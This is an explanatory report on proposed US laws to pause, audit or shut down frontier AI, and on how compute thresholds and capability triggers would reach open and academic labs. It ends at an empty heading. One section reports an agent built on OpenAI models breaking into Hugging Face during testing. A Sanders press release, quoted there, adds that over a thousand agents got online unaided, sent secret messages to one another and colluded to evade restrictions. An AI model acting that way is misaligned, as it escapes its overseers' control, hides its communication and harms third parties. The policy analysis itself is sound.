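# How Bills to Slow Frontier AI Could Affect Open-Source and Academic Research

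## The bills and the researchers outside the largest labs

Between September 2025 and September 2026, members of the U.S. Congress proposed at least six measures to slow the most advanced AI, halt it in an emergency, or open it to federal inspection. None has become law. The sponsors have in mind a few companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

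Statutes rarely name companies. They describe a product or an activity, and anyone who fits the description has to comply. Some of the AI bills define their target by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and apply a duty or ban above a set threshold. Others go by money spent or earned, or by what a model can do. A university group, a non-profit lab or a developer who posts a model online might fit one of these descriptions despite having little in common with OpenAI. Even a law that doesn't apply to them can change which models they have to work with, because much research outside the large labs starts from models that someone else trained and released. The question is how a law written for a few companies could bind people who are not at the frontier, and how much of that its supporters want.

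### Open models and their users

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, releases its Kimi models this way. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, are fully open. Both organisations are open labs, a term that covers any company, non-profit or public body that develops models and publishes their weights. Moonshot competes commercially with the American frontier companies, while the Allen Institute builds models largely so that other people can study them.

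Few university departments can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most begin with published weights. A group might fine-tune a model on medical records or legal texts, which produces a derivative model. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network arrives at its output, need to read its internal activations, which a company's paid interface normally does not expose. Researchers who keep a local copy of the weights can also replicate an experiment on the same model, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model at any time. With a fully open model, they can also check whether the test questions were in the training data, or retrain the model with some documents left out.

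The AI industry made a version of this case to Washington in the summer of 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 24 letter organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signers argued that open weights let a broad community of researchers examine how models behave, find vulnerabilities and build safeguards, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Besides its scientific arguments, the letter served commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips on which open-weight models run, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published its own position, calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and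 adding that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

### The six proposals

| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status, December 2026 | Main lever | Chief effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 2025 | Pending; no floor debate as of June | Federal testing before deployment | Visibility |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Sen. Sanders (I) | March 2026 | Pending; sent to Senate Commerce Committee | Construction stop | Slowing |
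| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Reps. Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 2026 | In House Homeland Security Committee | Shutdown order | Slowing, in an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 2026 | Pending; revised outline, no new text | Reporting and audits | Visibility |
| Senate draft, untitled | Sens. Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Press reports, September 2026 | No text as of mid-September | Duty of care, power to block releases | Slowing, case by case |
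| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493; H.R. 10538) | Sen. Sanders (I), Rep. Casar (D) | September 2026 | Pending | Ban and pause | Slowing |

Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills under new numbers, perhaps with new wording, so the present texts matter mostly as templates.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll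 Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, calls this effectively a permitting system and notes that the head of the agency would decide what counts as "advanced" and could revise that definition as the technology changes. The bill's text alone therefore doesn't establish which projects the pause would stop in, say, 2029.

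Superintelligence generally means AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains, but the wording differs between bills and even between versions of one bill. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, the Associated Press saw the bill before its release. Its story, carried by ABC News as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The difference between matching and exceeding human ability could decide whether a given model is legal. The bill also bans systems with what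 it calls precursor characteristics, traits it treats as early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to modify their own functions.

Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dates from March 25 and regulates hardware instead of models. Its key clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly lifts the moratorium. It sets no end date. Academics who rent computing time from commercial providers would face scarcer supply and higher prices, whatever the size of their own projects.

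By contrast, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would mainly gather information. It defines "advanced" systems as those trained using more than 10^26 operations, according to the bill summary on CongressDocket, a tracking site. Developers would have to give an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy detailed information about such a system, including its data, weights and architecture, before they could deploy it. Within 360 days the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which could include nationalization as an option, according to the bill text reproduced on Congress.wiki. The bill does not cover training or internal use. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an otherwise supportive analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours closing that gap. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a third-party tracker, had recorded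 no floor debate on the bill by June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers above a compute threshold to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and would require the larger ones to undergo outside audits. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model when catastrophe is imminent. Much of the dispute over the bill concerns state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations in these areas. A revised outline that Trahan published on November 19 would preserve state laws that give the public stronger protection, but new bill text had not followed a week later, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

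Two of the proposals would give the government powers to hold in reserve. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It is the narrowest of the six because of its thresholds, which are $100 million in computing to train the system and, for an operator offering it to others, $500 million earned from it in the prior year. The Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in federal court. All that is known of the draft comes from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to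 the talks, who spoke to Reuters. Stan (2026) summarises their accounts in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. How far the draft would apply to open developers won't be known until a text appears.

### Why the bills came in 2026

In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known public platform for sharing open models. OpenAI said the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation (finding and using weaknesses in computer systems). *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) connects the Kill Switch Act directly to OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure.

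Sanders's office gives a more alarming account of events at OpenAI that came to light that month. It says that more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release, which was meant to win support for a ban, does not name Hugging Face. But OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, so the core of the episode is not in dispute.

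For people who publish open models, the incident is an odd basis for new law, because the intruder was an unreleased model inside a closed lab and the victim hosts open models. The incident shows that a leading company can lose control of an agent during testing, but it is weak evidence for restricting the release of weights. It is also unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered it. The bill applies to systems offered to third parties, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast points out that this breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

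The second push came from inside the industry. On July 28, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Willison quotes. Its signers included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They worried about companies racing one another while AI takes over more of AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for much less than the domestic pause Sanders proposed five weeks later. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind also gave statements supporting his bill, though the engineer stressed that he did not speak for his employer.

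By September the subject had become a central political issue. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligent AI (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later, Solender described lawmakers' alarm after Anthropic insiders warned that AI could end humanity (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026).

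### The next Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. He predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act would pass in the first months of 2027, and expected safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. With 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House if every member voted. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), says any such law faces steep odds while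 he is in office, but mentions that AI provisions could be attached to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

Democrats' plans differ a good deal in what they would require of a small lab. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails, and her office says she will push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability when AI systems cause harm. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, and wants the Kill Switch Act passed before he joins the House leadership in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona's top priorities for the first day are a pause and a superintelligence ban. If Hashim is right about mandatory approval, open labs should watch the testing and approval bills at least as closely as the ban.

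A narrower idea is to target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna of California planned a broad regulatory bill that included a temporary ban on it, as Common Dreams reported in *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026), and Casar has planned a "skinny bill" on the same subject. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, proposes in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that a joint committee of both chambers take up automated AI research. A short bill on one subject may be safer for academics than a general pause, but university groups also build agents that write and test machine-learning code. Without a compute threshold or a similar limit on size, a ban on the activity would apply to them as much as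 to OpenAI.

### Unforeseen, unwanted and intended effects

Critics of these bills often speak of "unintended consequences", a phrase that runs together effects with quite different remedies.

Some effects arise because the drafters did not think of a particular case. The Kill Switch Act may not cover the breach that prompted it, which looks like an oversight of this kind. The September 3 summary of the superintelligence ban may have the opposite problem of covering too much. It includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance. Developers publish weights to make models easy to modify, so the phrase would affect an open-weight model more than a closed model of the same ability. Sanders and Casar do not mention open weights in the summary, and it is hard to know whether they had them in mind. Better drafting can fix such oversights, often with little effect on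 what the bill is meant to do.

Other effects are foreseen but unwanted. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. On the day of the first announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank opposed to the ban, called it "a profound mistake" and objected that it would hold back medicine and scientific research (ITIF, 2026). The sponsors released the bill almost three weeks later, so they almost certainly knew that some useful research might stop, and evidently judged the risk worth taking. The usual remedy is a carve-out, a clause that exempts named people, purposes or sizes of project, but every carve-out also creates a loophole that others could use.

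Supporters want some of the bills' effects on researchers outside the largest labs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill starts from the premise that superintelligence developed anywhere on Earth threatens everyone. For people who accept that premise, it doesn't matter whether the developer is a company or a university, and releasing a dangerous model's weights is worse than a closed launch because nobody can take the copies back. The superintelligence ban fits this view because it applies to any "person or entity". These supporters don't consider it a flaw that such a law would cover a non-profit lab. To change their minds, an opponent has to dispute the premise or show that the model in question is nowhere near dangerous.

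Backers of the same bill can disagree about whether a clause's effect on researchers is intended. Sanders directs his rhetoric at "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", which suggests that he would regard the prosecution of a graduate student as an accident. Some of those who support his bill because they fear extinction would want no exception for the student. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited both sponsors with taking the danger seriously but withheld its endorsement, asking for "a more measured approach".

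## Compute limits and the projects they reach

Three of the six proposals use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, but people easily confuse it with a computer's speed. The US reporting threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Biden signed and President Trump later revoked, was 10^26 operations in total. SecurityWeek's 2024 explainer, *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*, mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second".

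### From parameters to operations to dollars

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters, the ones the model uses to process each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training data. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to tell whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

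The Allen Institute's Olmo 2 32B, from March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training compute works out to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

Many newer models are sparse, which means they divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. A sparse model with a trillion parameters might have only 50 billion active at a time, and only those count in the compute calculation. Training it on 40 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as training the Olmo model.

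Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process each token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

To estimate costs in dollars, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2 an hour. One dollar then buys 7.2 × 10^17 operations. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. The Olmo-sized model would cost $1.6 million, the sparse model $17 million and Llama 3.1 405B about $53 million. These figures are rough because rents vary and newer chips do more work per dollar. At $4 an hour, every cost doubles. The figures also cover only the final run, and leave out salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments.

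### The thresholds in the bills

The superintelligence ban has the lowest compute threshold of the American bills. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 gave no figure. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the longer summary released with the bill, the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations.

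A project below 10^25 would escape the pause but not necessarily the rest of the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill separately forbids anyone to develop or possess a system that shows even one precursor characteristic. That ban depends on what a system can do, so using little training compute would not exempt a project from it.

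Two bills use a threshold ten times higher. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, also uses 10^26. Its reporting duties would apply from the day a developer crossed that threshold, regardless of revenue, but its heavier duties also depend on the developer's finances.

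The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million in training costs. At the prices above, that buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, which puts the bill between the other two levels. As chips improved, the same money would buy more operations, so the threshold would rise in computing terms.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra testing and reporting duties. A developer can cross that line and continue, whereas under the Sanders bill it would have to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and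 monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

| Proposal or law | Threshold | Approximate cost of one run | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement, lower limit | 10^22 | $14,000 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft agreement, upper limit | 10^24 | $1.4 million | Ban on the training run |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | 10^25 | $14 million | Pause |
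| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $14 million | Extra duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | $100 million, or about 7 × 10^25 | $100 million | Shutdown capability |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Above 10^26 | $140 million | Federal testing before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | $140 million | Transparency and incident reports |

### Open and academic models above each threshold

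Nobody can make a complete count, because many developers do not publish the numbers that go into the formula. Scher and colleagues plotted well-known models using data from the research group Epoch AI, and they note that only some have confident estimates. Several open labs do publish their parameter and token counts, and the table below applies the formula to those. For DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, the table gives the Epoch-based estimates that Scher and colleagues cite.

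| Model | Developer, year | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | EleutherAI, 2023 | 12 billion × 0.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| Olmo 2 32B | Allen Institute, 2025 | 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, 2025 | 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | About 4 × 10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | Epoch AI estimate | About 5 × 10^24 |
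| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities, 2025 | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia, 2024 | 340 billion × 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

None of these eight models reaches 10^26. Two exceed 10^25, and both come from very large companies. Seven exceed 10^24, including the models from the Allen Institute and the Swiss universities, and all eight exceed 10^22.

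The table covers only a sample of models and stops in 2025. Both models above 10^25 date from 2024 and use all their parameters for every token. Open labs then turned to sparse designs, which kept their training compute down for a while. But a successor to Kimi K2 with twice the active parameters and twice the data would need four times the compute, or 1.2 × 10^25. Some of the leading open-weight models of late 2026 have probably passed 10^25 already.

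The Sanders pause would therefore mostly affect open labs that compete near the frontier. Few academics would train models large enough to trigger it. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, comes closest and would have reached the threshold with 60% more training data. A similar publicly funded American project with a slightly larger budget would have to stop and wait for the new department. Under the 10^26 bills, the same project could grow more than tenfold before reaching the limit.

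### Where the measure breaks

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10^25 operations to train today would then take about 3 × 10^24 next year, and less than 10^24 in a little over two years. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

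The factor of three comes from research published in 2024 and may now be too low. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have recently improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

As training gets cheaper, a university can build better models every year without crossing a compute threshold fixed in law. But models with dangerous abilities can also fall below that threshold, so officials who take the danger seriously will want to lower it. A threshold that started at 10^25 and fell by a factor of three each year would reach 10^24 in about two years and 10^22 in a little over six, when it would apply to ordinary academic work. The power to revise a definition may matter more to universities than the number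 in the first version of a bill, and S. 2938 at least requires Congress to vote on any change.

The formula also describes only the first stage of training. Afterwards, most labs use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the ones that a grader scores highly. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six more. Suppose an open lab uses 8.1 × 10^24 operations to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 27 trillion tokens, which keeps it below the Sanders threshold. If the lab then runs reinforcement learning on 10 trillion tokens of attempts, it adds 4 × 10^24 operations and exceeds the threshold. Whether the pause covers this model depends on whether the second stage counts as training.

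Synthetic data, meaning text generated by one model and used to train another, raises the same question. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. S. 2938 is less clear. It defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run models as well as to train them, which would support counting synthetic data, but its definition of a covered system refers to the computing power with which the system "was trained". A small lab that downloads a public dataset generated by someone else's model might be unable to calculate the total, because it has no record of how much computing power was used to generate the text.

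Fine-tuning matters most to universities. Fine-tuning every parameter of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens costs roughly $3,400 and takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the compute Meta used. If the law counts only the new work, the project is tiny by any standard in these bills. If the law adds the base model's total, a graduate student who spends a few thousand dollars has produced a system counted at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the Sanders threshold. The definition, as Stan reports it, allows either reading.

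If lawmakers did not add the base model's total, a company could split one large run into several stages, each below the threshold, and call every stage after the first a modification. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a compromise. Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which no ordinary fine-tuning project approaches. The rule would still cover a company that trained a model in two equal stages.

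S. 2938 has no such test. It treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as its developer, without defining how much change is substantial. For now the clause would probably affect few people outside the companies, since no model in the table above reaches 10^26. It would start to affect universities once an open lab released weights above that level.

Distillation also weakens the measure, because a threshold that counts only the final training run misses most of the compute behind a distilled model. Suppose a group uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, or about $67,000. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23, about 17 times as much, and training Llama took far more than either. The small model will not match Llama, but it can acquire abilities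 that it would never have learned with its own training compute alone. A threshold that also counted the larger model's training would bring thousands of small research models under rules meant for frontier models.

### Why supporters use it anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. A developer can use N and D to work out whether a rule applies before spending any money. It can test a model's capabilities only after training it, which is too late if a law is meant to prevent dangerous systems from existing. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

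Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. An inspector can count chips and check how their owner uses them without judging a research idea.

A threshold of 10^25 operations or more spares nearly all academics who train their own models. When the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100 chips in early 2024, it was among the largest in academia. At the speeds assumed above, training one model on the entire cluster would take about 16 months to reach 10^25 operations and 13 years to reach 10^26. Universities share such clusters among hundreds of people, so neither is likely. It is less certain that the threshold spares people who modify large models trained by others, because that depends on provisions that most of the bills lack.

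A high threshold also gives small projects some legal certainty. A student training a model with a billion parameters can tell without a lawyer that it is far below the threshold. For universities, this is an advantage over a rule based on capabilities.

### How far down the MIRI draft goes

The same reasoning leads to very different results when the threshold is low. The MIRI draft is not before Congress, and its authors say the political will for it does not yet exist, but it is a useful, detailed account of what a halt might require if its designers put certainty ahead of convenience. The authors argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, so they chose a cautious limit. They acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were only slightly above it.

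The draft's ban would apply to new training, not existing models, and it aims to preserve access to current AI that its authors consider safe. A university could presumably keep studying the weights it already has, but it could not train another Olmo 2 32B, which took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the upper limit of 10^24. It would need approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A model with 7 billion parameters enters that range after about 240 billion tokens, a small amount of data by current standards. Pythia 12B also falls within the range. It is one of the models that EleutherAI, a non-profit, built so that researchers could study how language models learn.

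As a condition of approval, inspectors would check that training runs in the monitored range used only approved methods, for example from a whitelist, and no novel algorithms. This would be harder on academics than on companies. A company that wants a customised model for its call centre could use approved methods, but a machine-learning department exists largely to try new ones. It would have to test them below 10^22 operations, and only if the draft's separate restrictions on research allowed the topic. The paper calls for explicit exceptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars, so a group working on a narrow scientific model might fare better than one working on language models.

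The limit on chips would affect even more projects. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to those facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Princeton announced a cluster of 300 in 2024, nearly 19 times the limit, and the Texas cluster is more than 37 times the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a bit more than twice the H100's peak speed, so a single server with eight of them would exceed the limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

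Sixteen chips alone pose little threat. At the assumed speed, they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. The limit is low because several small clusters could work together and because more efficient training makes each chip more useful every year. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving, even widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable. This is one of their reasons for restricting research as well as hardware.

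Universities could comply by turning their computing centres into monitored sites or by moving their chips to shared ones. Many already run large machines centrally, so this would be possible, but a professor could no longer buy three servers on a grant and keep them in the department. The rule would burden nearly every serious machine-learning group in the country, and the draft's supporters would think that justified.

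### Data centers and university clusters

Sanders's data center bill has no compute threshold. Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an "artificial intelligence data center" if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale". A site also counts if it has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity or peak load and either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling on its hardware. The bill has no exemption for universities.

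The 20-megawatt test protects universities by a wide margin. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so with cooling and other overheads a 20-megawatt site could run roughly 13,000 chips, which together could perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. The 600 chips in the Texas cluster would draw less than one megawatt. The rack test, by contrast, excludes hardly any modern AI machines, because two H100 servers are enough to bring a rack to 20 kilowatts.

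But the phrase "at scale" could remove that protection. The bill doesn't define it, and a site that meets that description counts as an AI data center however little power it uses. A cluster of 600 chips isn't large next to Meta's facilities, but a regulator might consider it large compared with ordinary university computing, especially if it trains language models for a whole campus. A university's lawyers would have to advise on an expensive purchase without knowing which comparison a court would make.

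The power test can also cover machines that have little to do with AI. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, uses liquid cooling and can draw more than 20 megawatts. University scientists use it for work such as climate and materials research. It would qualify as an AI data center even if nobody ran an AI model on it. The definition also combines all the buildings and equipment on connected sites under one owner, and a large research campus can use more than 20 megawatts in total. On a literal reading, a single liquid-cooled rack might make the whole campus an AI data center. A court would probably reject that reading because it is far from the bill's purpose, but a sentence limiting the power count to computing equipment would remove the doubt.

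The ban on upgrades would probably hurt any university site that did qualify more than the ban on construction would. Owners commonly replace academic clusters after about five years. The bill doesn't specify whether installing new chips in an existing room or replacing a broken server counts as an upgrade. Under the bill, work may not "commence or proceed", so a half-finished installation would have to stop. To lift the ban, Congress would have to pass laws on product approval, job losses, wealth sharing, electricity bills and several other subjects.

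One condition for lifting the moratorium would be especially awkward for public research. The new laws would have to ensure that no government subsidy goes toward building, upgrading or operating any AI data center built or upgraded afterwards. Amazon or Microsoft would lose tax breaks, but much of academic computing is funded by state budgets and federal grants. If a National Science Foundation grant counts as a subsidy, a university cluster that met the definition of an AI data center could never receive one, even after the moratorium ended. A later Congress could drop the condition, but as written it would favour companies that can pay for their own machines.

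A bill in the previous U.S. Congress gave drafters a cleaner model. It defined a covered data center by its theoretical maximum computing capacity, with the threshold set at 10^20 operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, far more than any academic cluster has, and it also exceeds the capacity of the Frontier supercomputer. But this definition would do little for people who object to data centers' electricity and water use. Sanders's bill is meant to address those complaints as well as the dangers of AI, which helps explain why its threshold is in megawatts.

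Some who want superintelligence banned doubt that the moratorium would do much for safety. The advocacy group ControlAI argues in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that a domestic ban on new data centers constrains only one part of the supply chain, and that companies could still reach superintelligence through better algorithms or facilities abroad. Existing American data centers would also keep running, so a company with a hundred thousand chips already installed could train well past 10^26 operations without building a new data center. A university that had put off buying its first large cluster would have no comparable stock of chips.

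## Bans triggered by early signs of superintelligence

The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar introduced as S. 5493 would pause work on systems above a compute threshold, but its ban on precursor characteristics depends on what a system can do. Someone has to train and test a model to find out whether it can break into a computer network.

A capability trigger of this kind can cover distilled and cheaply trained models that a compute threshold misses, as well as models in which fine-tuning has brought out an ability the original developer never noticed. Legislators who fear the ability have good reason to regulate it directly. But a trigger with no minimum size also applies to every small model that a student trains or modifies, and the student can no longer determine whether the model is exempt by calculating its training compute.

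### The six precursor characteristics

The bill lists six traits that it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, Reason reports, and its general test for such a trait is whether it "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, possessing or funding a system that displays even one. Reason names two of the six, hacking and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which is first on the list. Roll Call names three more: helping design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and self-modification.

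For each of the five traits, the table lists a reason to fear it and an ordinary research project that might show it if a court read the wording literally. Only the first column comes from accounts of the bill.

| Trait | Why it might be an early sign of danger | Research that might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Progress could outrun human oversight | Software that searches for better network designs |
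| Circumventing restrictions to hack into computers | A system could escape its developer's control | An agent that finds security flaws so that owners can fix them |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A system or its user could kill on a large scale | A model that predicts which mutations help a virus evade antibodies |
| Deceiving humans | A system could hide its abilities from testers | A poker program that bluffs |
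| Modifying its own functions | A system could remove its own safeguards | A model that keeps learning while people use it |

Weapons design fits the list awkwardly because it is hard to see how it "could lead to" superintelligence. The ability to help someone make a pathogen is dangerous, but it would not make a model any smarter.

A court could read the phrase as a limit, so that a trait counts only if it might actually help bring about superintelligence. The poker program would then be legal. Even this reading would leave room for argument, because "could" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Or the court could read the phrase as the definition and the six traits as examples. Unlisted traits, such as a longer memory or stronger mathematical reasoning, might then count too, because they could plausibly contribute to superintelligence. Reason takes the simplest view, that any listed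 trait is enough by itself.

The 10^25 threshold doesn't seem to protect small projects from this list, because *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports it only for the pause on advanced AI.

This wording may also reappear in a later bill. When a podcast interviewer asked Casar how his planned "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A short bill that borrowed from S. 5493 would therefore have to rely on the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

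### From "match" to "exceed"

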